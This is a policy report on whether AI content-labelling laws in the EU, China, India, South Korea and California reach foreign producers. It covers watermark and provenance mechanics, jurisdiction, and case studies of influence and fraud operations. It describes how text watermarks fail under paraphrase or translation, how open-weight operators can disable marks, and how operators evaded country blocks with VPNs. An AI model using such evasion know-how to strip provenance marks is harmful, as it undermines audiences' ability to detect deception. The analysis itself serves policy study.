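# Can AI content labelling rules be enforced against producers in other countries?

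## What do AI labelling rules require, and why does the producer's location matter?

AI content labelling rules are laws that require people and companies to disclose when they have used artificial intelligence to make or alter text, images, sound recordings or video. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and California have such laws. The European and Californian rules took effect in the same week of August 2026, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. EU lawmakers said they aimed to reduce impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. But a video made in one country can reach viewers in almost any other, and producers who want to deceive those viewers have little reason to disclose that they used AI. How well the rules work therefore depends on who the producer is, where it is based, and what it could lose by breaking them.

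### Labels for people, marks for software

AI labelling rules cover two kinds of disclosure. A *visible label* is a notice, seen or heard, that tells the audience AI made or altered the content. The publisher provides it. A *machine-readable mark* is a signal in the content, or attached to it, that lets software detect the same thing. In public debate, people often call both "watermarking". Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU and found that lawmakers also use the terms inconsistently.

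Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes both duties, each on a different party. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and it covers emotion-recognition systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the clearest account of who must do what, though they do not bind the courts.

A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark, and must give the public a way to detect it. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an advertising agency that makes a deepfake (an AI-made image, recording or video that could pass for an authentic one). Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the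 public about matters of public interest. The provider's mark does not meet this requirement, because viewers cannot see it without a tool. A company that makes deepfakes with an image generator it built has both sets of duties.

The rules have wide exceptions. A private person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media does not have to label it, although the provider of the software should still have marked the file. Published text needs no label if a human editor has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Satire and fiction need only a discreet disclosure, and grammar correction and routine retouching need no mark.

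A *platform* is a service, such as a social network or video site, that carries content made by others. Article 50 puts no duties on a platform merely for carrying a deepfake. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and separate EU law puts some duties on the largest platforms.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives the practical details. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the drafters concluded that no single marking method is reliable enough. Under the code, providers should therefore in most cases use both an imperceptible watermark and, where the file format allows it, signed metadata. Deployers may use an EU icon or their own label with the capital letters "AI". On a video, the label must appear at the start and again at regular intervals.

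### How the marks work

A *watermark* is a machine-readable mark embedded in the content itself, such as in its pixels, sound or choice of words. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most points several tokens would do about equally well. To watermark the text, the company running the model uses a formula that favours some of these tokens over others, based on a secret key and the preceding words. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how often the favoured tokens appear.

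Suppose, to simplify, that the key selects half of the vocabulary at each step. A person writing 400 tokens without the key will use words from the selected half about 200 times, give or take 10. If a watermarked model uses them 60 per cent of the time, the count is 240, which would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 passages. In a 20-token passage, the same rate gives 12 instead of the 10 expected by chance, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

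In practice, too, text watermarks are harder to detect in short passages. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of Google's SynthID-Text, on which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, bases its text watermark. A detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. It did hardly better than chance on computer code, where the model has little freedom in choosing the next token. The companies' own detectors may well be better than the simple one in this test, but outsiders have no way to check. A text watermark stays mostly detectable after light editing, but paraphrasing by another model weakens it a great deal and translation destroys it.

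*Provenance metadata* is a signed record, attached to a file, of what made the file and how it has been edited since. The main standard comes from a coalition called C2PA. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard records statements about the file, including whether AI produced it. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file at all. Then it signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Other software can check the signature against the matching public key and consult a list of trusted signers to see whether the key belongs to one of them. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

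A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the record or the file since the signing, but not that the picture is true. C2PA also acknowledges that its standard is optional and that anyone can remove the record from a file. One remedy is to add a watermark that lets software find a stored copy of the record, which is partly why the EU code calls for both a signed record and a watermark.

### Whoever runs the model decides

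Both techniques need the cooperation of whoever operates the generator. For a service such as Claude, that is the company that provides it. Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls and gives users no way to switch off the text watermark.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can run on their own machines after downloading its parameters, the numbers set by training. The downloader then controls every later step, including the one that adds a text watermark. An experiment by Nemecek and colleagues illustrates this. They had two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each answer the same 500 questions with the watermark on and with it off. The researchers changed only the settings, not the weights. Metadata is even easier to leave out, since the operator can save the file without it.

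*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes two ways developers can try to build a watermark into a model's weights. They can train a new model on the watermarked output of an older one, so that it learns the same statistical pattern, or add a small secret bias to the weights after training. Souverain compared existing watermarking methods with the four qualities the AI Act requires (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable) and found none that had all four. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reported that an early draft of the EU code nevertheless suggested watermarks in the weights for open models.

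The law has a gap here too. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not a model that someone else must still build into a system. The Commission only encourages the model's developer to add marks. The duty falls instead on whoever builds the system and offers it or puts it to use, who may not want to comply. No one can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Making a rule, judging a case, compelling obedience

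If an operator in the EU refuses to comply, a regulator can fine it and, if necessary, have its assets seized. If the operator is elsewhere, what the authorities can do depends on which of three state powers is involved.

Of the forms of state jurisdiction, the power to make rules, called jurisdiction to prescribe, reaches furthest. International law lets a state regulate conduct abroad if there is a "genuine connection" between the two, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists a substantial effect inside the state's territory among the accepted grounds. American courts have long applied competition law on this basis to foreign price-fixing that was meant to raise prices in the United States and did. A labelling rule for deepfakes that deceive people at home rests on similar reasoning. It is therefore ordinary for a legislature to include foreign producers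 in its law, and it needs no other government's permission to do so.

Courts and tribunals have jurisdiction to adjudicate, which is the power to judge a case. They can sometimes rule against a defendant who never appears, but someone must then enforce the ruling. Courts in other countries are unlikely to do so, because states typically do not enforce one another's penal, tax or regulatory rules, and a fine for a missing label is a regulatory penalty.

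The American Society of International Law (ASIL) defines jurisdiction to enforce as the ability to "induce or compel compliance" or to punish noncompliance. This power normally stops at the border, so police cannot search an office or seize a server in another country on their own authority. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) that even US investigations abroad need at least the host country's acquiescence and preferably its help. States can request help through formal channels called *mutual legal assistance*, which often rest on a treaty.

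However, the word "induce" in ASIL's definition leaves room for indirect pressure on foreign producers. A state can act on what is within its own territory, including a foreign producer's local subsidiary, bank account or customers, or a local firm the producer depends on. Being abroad protects a producer only to the extent that it has no such ties to the state.

### Three producers

Producers abroad differ enormously on that score, and three invented examples mark out the range.

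**Producer A** is a large foreign AI company with customers in the EU, which makes it a provider. Real examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all among the 266 signatories to the code of practice that the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not on the list, though a company may comply without signing. A can lose its European revenue, its contracts with European businesses and its reputation with regulators.

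There is fair evidence that the law changes what such companies do. Fábrega and colleagues note that developers have little commercial reason to mark their output, and cite reports that OpenAI held back a text watermark in 2024 partly for fear of losing users. In 2026 Anthropic began marking the text and files that its new models generate. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), reported that the company did so to comply with the EU's rules. Anthropic says the marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". It is unclear how well they work, since outsiders cannot yet audit the system.

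**Producer B** is a fraud group abroad. It runs an open-weight model on its own machines and buys social media adverts in which a deepfaked celebrity recommends an investment. The EU's rules formally cover it. The Commission's guidelines give nearly the same case as an example, in which a company in a third country that makes a celebrity deepfake for an advert shown in the Union is a deployer and must label it visibly. But an honest label would ruin the fraud, and people who already risk prison for theft are unlikely to worry about a fine for poor disclosure. B has no European office and hides its identity. It does, however, rely on other companies for an advertising account, a way to pay for the adverts, a website to send victims to and a way to collect their money.

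**Producer C** is a state-backed influence operation, in which a government agency or its contractor publishes under false identities to sway opinion in another country. Much of its output may be text on matters of public interest, which the labelling duty covers. Foreign police would need the consent of the host government, which is paying for the operation. C also collects no money from its audience, so there are fewer companies to approach than with B. It still needs accounts, and platforms willing to carry its posts.

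If B or C uses A's service instead of an open-weight model, the output will carry A's mark unless the operator removes it. A rule that binds A therefore leads to marks on some of what B and C make, since not all operators are careful enough to avoid this.

A labelling rule can thus work against a foreign producer in two ways. First, it can change what the producer does, but only if the producer has something to lose and believes that a regulator can take it away. This is true of A but not of B. Second, the authorities, and the companies they pressure, can act on something the producer needs, such as its advertising account, web host or bank. An intermediary like this is a *chokepoint* if many offenders depend on it and would struggle to replace it. The authorities can use this second route without B's cooperation, and without even knowing who B is. It may remove B's advert without ever getting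 it labelled, and its effect then depends on how quickly B can put up another.

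## Which producers abroad do the laws claim to cover?

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the five laws. It can cover a company that has never sold anything in Europe if that company posts a single deepfake online. The laws in China, India, South Korea and California apply mainly to companies that offer an AI system or a platform to the public, so they cover A but not most of what B and C do.

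### The four duties of Article 50

The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*, places two duties on providers and two on deployers. The first requires providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Commission counts AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or writing to strangers, among these systems, and expects an agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts.

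The second duty is the machine-readable mark. Under the Act, the marks must work only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the state of the art. Source code and very short strings of text need no mark.

The third duty applies to deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by bodily traits, and has little to do with published content. The fourth requires deepfakes and certain texts to carry a visible label that the audience can notice at first exposure.

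"Deepfake" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake must closely resemble someone or something that exists or plausibly could exist, and must falsely appear authentic. An invented doctor who praises a slimming pill can therefore count.

The duty to label text is narrower, but it still covers much of what C publishes, because politics, public health and security are all matters of public interest. The exemption for human-reviewed text is of little use to C. The Commission expects the name and contact details of whoever takes editorial responsibility to be easy to find, and a network of false news sites cannot honestly meet that condition.

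### How a producer abroad comes under the Act

Article 2(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, sets out who has these duties. Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are established and whether or not they charge for it. An American chatbot company with subscribers in Spain is a simple example.

Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, which can include local agencies hired by foreign clients. If an advertising agency in Riga decides to use AI to make a deepfake for a client in Dubai, the agency is the deployer. The client is not a deployer if it had no control over whether and how the agency used AI.

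Point (c) covers providers and deployers in a third country (one outside the EU) where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies to B and C, and much depends on the word "used". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) pointed out a mismatch between this clause and one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union. A producer could defend itself under the recital's wording by arguing that it never aimed at Europe, but that would be no defence under the clause's wording.

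The Commission takes a middle position in its guidelines, and that position differs by role. A deployer abroad has to label its content if it foresees that the content will be distributed and used in the Union. Posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet is enough to meet this condition. The deployer is exempt only if the content reaches Europeans through channels it could not foresee or control.

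The Commission's reading is very wide. It would apply European labelling law to a political party in Brazil that posts an unlabelled deepfake of a rival, in Portuguese and for Brazilian voters. International law requires a "genuine connection", which is weak in such a case, and a court might require a stronger one. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a case about consumer contracts, the EU's Court of Justice held that a trader was not directing its business to a member state merely because its website was accessible there. The Court also has the final say on interpreting the AI Act. This question hardly matters for B's advert, because B pays to show it to people in the EU, or for C, which also chooses its audience.

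The rules are more lenient for providers abroad. If a company has not offered its system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output there does not by itself bring the company under the Act. For example, a Korean company that sells an image app only in Korea is not covered just because a user's picture appears on a French forum. The authorities may still treat the picture as non-compliant, though the guidelines do not explain the consequences.

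It is also open to argument whether B is a provider and so must put a machine-readable mark on its output. A provider is someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making the system available on the EU market, and putting into service covers "own use in the Union". Read literally, these definitions exclude a fraud group that builds a generator abroad for its own use, and point (c) adds little to point (a) for providers. The Commission evidently reads the clause more broadly, because it discusses providers whose systems never entered the EU market. B's duty as a deployer to add a visible label is much clearer.

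### Who falls outside it

Private users do not have to label their deepfakes, but they become deployers once they gain a regular economic benefit from the activity or carry it out as part of a business, trade or freelance work. A lone fraudster who makes a living from deepfake adverts therefore counts as a professional, while a hobbyist abroad who makes a fake video of a European politician for amusement does not. Someone who posts on behalf of a professional deployer also counts as a professional, so C cannot avoid the labelling duty by directing individuals to post for it.

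Platforms have no duties under Article 50 for content they only carry, but a social network that offers its own image generator is the provider of that tool.

The Act's general exemption for open-source systems, in Article 2(12), does not extend to Article 50. Anyone who alters a generative system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of the new version, while the first provider remains responsible for the original. Article 50 does not cover models on their own, so it places no general duty on everyone who publishes model weights. But developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to limit serious risks, and the Commission suggests that marking at the model level may sometimes be part of meeting them.

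C has one possible defence that B lacks. Article 2(3) excludes AI that is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses it. It also excludes output used in the Union exclusively for those purposes, if the system was never on the EU market. The article does not specify whose national security it means, so a foreign intelligence service could try to rely on these exclusions.

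The better reading is probably against C. An operation that feeds voters stories about migration or energy prices would have difficulty meeting the "exclusively" condition. Article 2(4) separately exempts foreign public authorities when they use AI in law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU, subject to safeguards. That exemption would be unnecessary if foreign authorities were already outside the Act. The definition of a deployer also expressly includes public authorities.

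### Dates, fines and the status of the guidelines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, but it did not extend the deadline for visible labels. Deepfakes made before 2 August still need no label, whereas AI-written text made before that date needs one if it is first published on or after it.

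The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, or €60,000 at a turnover of €2 million.

Which authority supervises a producer depends on the system it runs. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is typical of A. It can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, but it can enter business premises only if they are "located in the Union". National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, handle most other cases, including B's and C's. A later section covers how any of these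 authorities would collect a fine from a company with no European office.

Much of this reading rests on guidelines from the European Commission. In a communication of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) approved only the content of a draft, because it needed time to translate the text before formal adoption. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, listed the guidelines as adopted and offered them in most EU languages. They are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

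### The code of practice and who signed it

The code of practice does not extend the law to anyone new. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed it as adequate.

The code is attractive because it makes dealing with the regulator easier. The authorities focus on whether a signatory has done what the code requires. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. Following the code can also reduce a fine, but it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes in its guide to Article 50.

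The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and listed 266 in November. Of those 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The provider section is also open to model developers and to companies that sell marking or detection tools. Some well-known providers are missing from the list, including the image generator Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

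The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania, and Greek and Lithuanian news outlets. The advertising agency McCann signed for offices in Belgrade, Podgorica, Sarajevo, Skopje and Tirana, all outside the EU. This shows that a deployer abroad will accept European rules if it has a reason to, which in McCann's case is presumably the clients it serves. But organisations that volunteer are naturally ones that put their own names on what they publish, and neither B nor C does that.

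### China, India, South Korea and California

China's rules, like the EU's, require both kinds of disclosure, but they divide the duties differently. According to AGORA's English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require the company that runs the generator to add machine-readable labels and, in many cases, visible ones too. The machine-readable label goes into the file's metadata and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number. Watermarks are optional. Users who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and label it with the platform's tools.

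Article 2 of the Chinese measures defines their reach only by reference to three earlier regulations. Conventus Law described the 2024 draft as covering companies that use the technologies governed by those regulations to provide internet information services "within China". One of the three, the 2023 regulation on generative AI, applies to services for the public in mainland China and provides for technical measures against services from abroad that break Chinese rules. A foreign company is thus covered if its service has an audience in China.

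China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a Chinese company whose generator serves only foreign customers may have no duty at home to label its output. Even on a service that the labelling measures cover, a user can ask for files without the visible label. The provider may agree after explaining the user's duties, and must then keep the records for at least six months. The metadata requirement has no such exception.

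India regulates synthetic content through intermediaries, its legal term for companies that store, transmit or otherwise handle other people's data. The February 2026 amendments to its Information Technology Rules require an intermediary whose tools can create synthetic audio or images to label that content prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata or a similar record of origin. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. The rules reach foreign companies through section 75 of their parent statute, the Information Technology Act 2000, which extends the Act to contraventions committed abroad by a person of any nationality if the conduct involves a computer or network in India. Almost any online service with Indian users meets that test. But the rules regulate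 intermediaries, and a group that makes deepfakes on its own machines and uploads them is only a user of one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has the most explicitly extraterritorial clause of these four. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, following the effects principle familiar from competition law. But the labelling duty in Article 31 binds only AI business operators, meaning those who develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so it doesn't cover someone who only uses a generator to make a video. The Act also exempts AI used only for national defence or security. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars).

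California's AI Transparency Act applies to anyone, wherever they are based, who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label and embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The Act does not cover text, which is much of what C produces. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to embed the hidden disclosure. The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

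| Law | Whom it binds | Connection with the territory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | System on the EU market, or output used in the EU | Yes | Yes, as a deployer | Probably; it may plead national security |
| China's labelling measures | Generators and platforms; users when they post | Service provided within China | If it serves the Chinese public | Only as a user of a Chinese platform | Only as a user of a Chinese platform |
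| India's IT rules | Intermediaries, including those with AI tools | Computer or network in India | Yes, if it has Indian users | Not directly | Not directly |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or offer AI | Effect on the Korean market or users | Yes, if it has Korean users | No | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users | Public access in California | Yes, if large enough | No | No |

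Several laws claim to cover A at once. An image generator with customers in Paris, Mumbai, Seoul and Los Angeles needs a mark that satisfies four sets of rules, and may find it simpler to mark everything, as Anthropic does with its new models. It is less clear which laws cover B and C, because they publish content rather than offer a service. Only the EU places a general duty to label on professional users of AI wherever they are, so B breaks EU law simply by showing Europeans an unlabelled celebrity deepfake. India's nearest equivalent is a rule that large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated. If B or C answers falsely, enforcement depends on the platform noticing.

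## Who makes harmful AI content, and how much of it comes from out of reach?

People who doubt labelling laws often assume that the worst producers are abroad, but few check this. The evidence is patchy. AI companies describe the users they ban, governments track foreign propaganda, and researchers collect reports of election deepfakes. Each group covers a different part of the problem, and few record where the producer was.

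### Influence operations

Operations like producer C's are the best documented. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reports every year on foreign manipulation of information. For 2025, EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents and attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It attributed the other 65 per cent, about 350 incidents, to neither country. One in four of the 540 incidents involved AI tools. These figures cannot show whether foreigners produce more harmful AI content than locals do, because the service looks only for foreign interference. The service also warns that its sample is not representative, since it does not monitor every region or language.

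AI companies know more about individual operations, because they can read what their users type. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Local employees did the centre's research, apparently without knowing who they worked for, and much of what it published was their own work rather than AI output. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims drew official denials. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to write updates for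 their bosses.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors. A labelling rule would have caught little of this. The EU's exemption for human-reviewed text might well apply to any article that an outlet's own editor reviewed and took responsibility for. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which are usually too short for a text watermark to be detectable.

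OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, but operators in both countries got in through VPNs, which route a connection through a computer elsewhere so that it seems to come from there. Blocking a country therefore does not keep out a determined user, and the company has to find and ban accounts one at a time.

A ban may not stop the operation either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own machines.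 None of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found seemed to come from OpenAI's models, and few people saw them. On Pixiv, a Japanese art site, one account that used the campaign's hashtag had posted five cartoons, four of them listed as AI-generated.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, also runs its own models. Recorded Future concluded in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network very likely writes articles with uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, reportedly helped pay for the servers. Nobody can ban CopyCop from a model it has already downloaded, but uncensored models follow instructions less reliably. Some of the network's articles appeared with the model's remarks about its own rewriting still in the text.

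Others use hosted services even when they have an alternative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT although they could have downloaded capable Chinese models. One group apparently worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI could not say why they chose an American product. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since one campaign opposed the American data centres it depends on, but it acknowledged that most of the posts got little or no response.

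Foreign campaigns also use European tools. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted nearly 600 pieces of falsified content from a Kremlin-linked campaign that began to use AI heavily. The researchers traced some of its images, including fake scenes of migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, to Flux, a generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. That company was within Europe's reach even though the campaign's operators were not.

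### Fraud

The evidence on fraud is thinner. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two scams that very likely operated from Cambodia, where earlier reporting found Chinese-led criminal groups running scam centres.

One of them, which OpenAI called "Date Bait", advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men through paid social media adverts, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed the men to staff on Telegram. The staff pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks" by bank transfer or digital wallet. Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers, and one user who asked it for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

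The other scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The group invented at least six law firms, impersonated the FBI's complaints centre and asked victims for a fee to recover their losses. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar. The FBI issued a public warning about the scheme.

Like producer B, both groups relied on advertising accounts, messaging services and payment channels. B runs an open-weight model, but these groups used a hosted one, so an American company could see what they were doing and cut them off. Neither case involved a deepfaked celebrity. Much of the AI output was private messages, which Article 50's labelling duty for text does not cover. But Article 50's disclosure duty for chatbots would probably have applied to the receptionist if the scammers had aimed it at Europeans after August 2026.

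OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) added a third likely Cambodian scam and a comment-spamming operation apparently run from the Philippines. A handful of cases from one company cannot show what share of AI-assisted fraud comes from Southeast Asia. OpenAI cannot observe groups that use other companies' models or their own, and it could not verify how much money the scammers claimed to have made. Police raids on scam compounds would not fill this gap by themselves, because counts of arrests and seized phones do not show how many adverts a compound made or whether it used AI.

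### Election deepfakes

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, collected reports of generative AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. IPIE (2025) found that political candidates and parties were the source of 25 per cent of the incidents, foreign actors 20 per cent and other sources 9 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent had no known source.

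The foreign share could therefore be from 20 per cent, if every unknown producer was local, to 66 per cent, if all were foreign. Among the incidents with a known source, 46 per cent came from parties and candidates and 37 per cent from foreigners. These figures may understate the foreign share, because covert operators hide their identity and parties often do not. The database also depends on what the media noticed, and it includes harmless uses. The panel classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful.

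Brookings, an American think tank, likewise concluded that where generative AI played a role in the 2024 elections, it either made up a small part of the false content or was used mainly by parties and candidates.

Other collections describe the deepfakes in more detail but not where their makers lived. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) sorted accounts by political leaning and posts by apparent intent. It found that, across the political spectrum, deepfake posts drew fewer views than other posts, and that many accounts that shared only a few deepfakes did so for benign reasons. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) drew on a database of political incidents that held 939 images and 502 videos by October 2025. The curators focus on English-language and often American cases to keep their annotations accurate, so the database is a poor guide to how much comes from elsewhere.

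The best-known election deepfake in the United States was made domestically. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant based in New Orleans, admitted creating the calls and said he meant them as a warning about AI. NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reported that he had allegedly hired a street magician in Louisiana to make the audio.

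The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, penalised both Kramer and the company that carried the calls within about eight months. It fined Kramer 6 million dollars. The carrier, Texas-based Lingo Telecom, agreed to pay 1 million, half of what the regulator had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The regulator did not need an AI labelling rule for this. The FCC (2024) based Kramer's proposed fine on spoofing, which means falsifying the number shown on the recipient's phone.

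Enforcement had limits even at home, where a jury acquitted Kramer of all the criminal charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Still, the authorities knew whom to charge, could put him on trial, and could penalise a carrier that had a business to protect. They would have had none of these advantages against a caller in Moscow who used a Russian carrier.

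### Where the person, the machine and the company are

The apparent origin of a message can be misleading, as it often was with spam. In the 2000s spammers sent much of their email through botnets, networks of computers they had infected with malicious software and controlled remotely. A message could arrive from a home computer in Brazil whose owner knew nothing about it, while the spammer lived in a country with working courts. Robert Soloway, who sent spam through hijacked computers, lived in Seattle, and Alan Ralsky, whose group used email to push up the price of Chinese shares, lived in Michigan. American courts sent both to prison.

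These convictions do not prove that most spammers lived within reach, because courts mainly convict people they can arrest. Some of the largest botnet operators lived in Russia. But anyone judging only by where the infected computers were would have wrongly concluded that Soloway and Ralsky were out of reach.

AI content has the same problem, and a producer can also claim to be an organisation in yet another country. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. CopyCop's likely operator, John Mark Dougan, is an American citizen living in Moscow, and the network's American-themed sites almost certainly sit at an internet address owned by the American company Akamai. A campaign that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone" spread comments in Argentina defending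 an alleged Russian cult leader. Some of its operators were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and the Pakistani part involved someone who did such work for hire.

| Case | Where the people apparently were | Services they used | Who they claimed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Louisiana | Texas telephone carrier | President Biden, with a false caller number |
| CopyCop | Moscow | Self-hosted models; American web host | Local news outlets in the US, France and elsewhere |
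| Burke Institute | Russia | ChatGPT | An expert community in Israel |
| Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | ChatGPT; Facebook | News outlets in Argentina |

A state can normally enforce its rules only on its own territory, so the three locations may put a person, a server and a company under the control of three different states. The United States cannot reach CopyCop's operator in Moscow, but it can reach CopyCop's American web host. If a Russian owned a company that was actually registered in Europe, the registration would give European authorities a means of enforcement that the Burke Institute's claims about itself do not.

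Estimates of where people are can also be wrong. OpenAI often has to infer an account's origin from the language of its prompts, its working hours and details users reveal by accident. In one case in its February report, the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during Chinese business hours. That is reasonable evidence, but a careful operator could fake most of it.

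### What nobody has counted

The premise is strongest for state-backed influence operations, many of which are run from Russia, China and Iran. It is weaker for election deepfakes, where parties and candidates are the largest group of known producers. For deepfake investment adverts like B's, there appears to be no published figure for the share that comes from abroad, let alone from countries that refuse to cooperate. Cambodia and Russia are both foreign to a European regulator, but they may respond very differently to a request for help.

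It is also unclear how many harmful producers use hosted models and how many run their own. This matters because marking depends on who runs the model. Company reports overstate the hosted share because they cover only the company's own users, and content found online often shows no sign of its origin. It is hard even to establish that AI was involved. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) suspected AI alteration in at least 35 videos from Russian sources between June and August 2026, but detection software was highly confident about only about ten of them.

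A better count would start with a random sample of harmful posts or adverts, whatever their origin, and trace each one to a person. Platforms are best placed to do this for adverts, since they hold the payment and login records. The count would also need to weight posts by audience, because a simple tally would treat them all as equal. In one Russian operation in OpenAI's February report, a single prompt produced seven tweets. One drew more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another drew 57 views on an account with 827.

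## Did compulsory labels on unsolicited email work?

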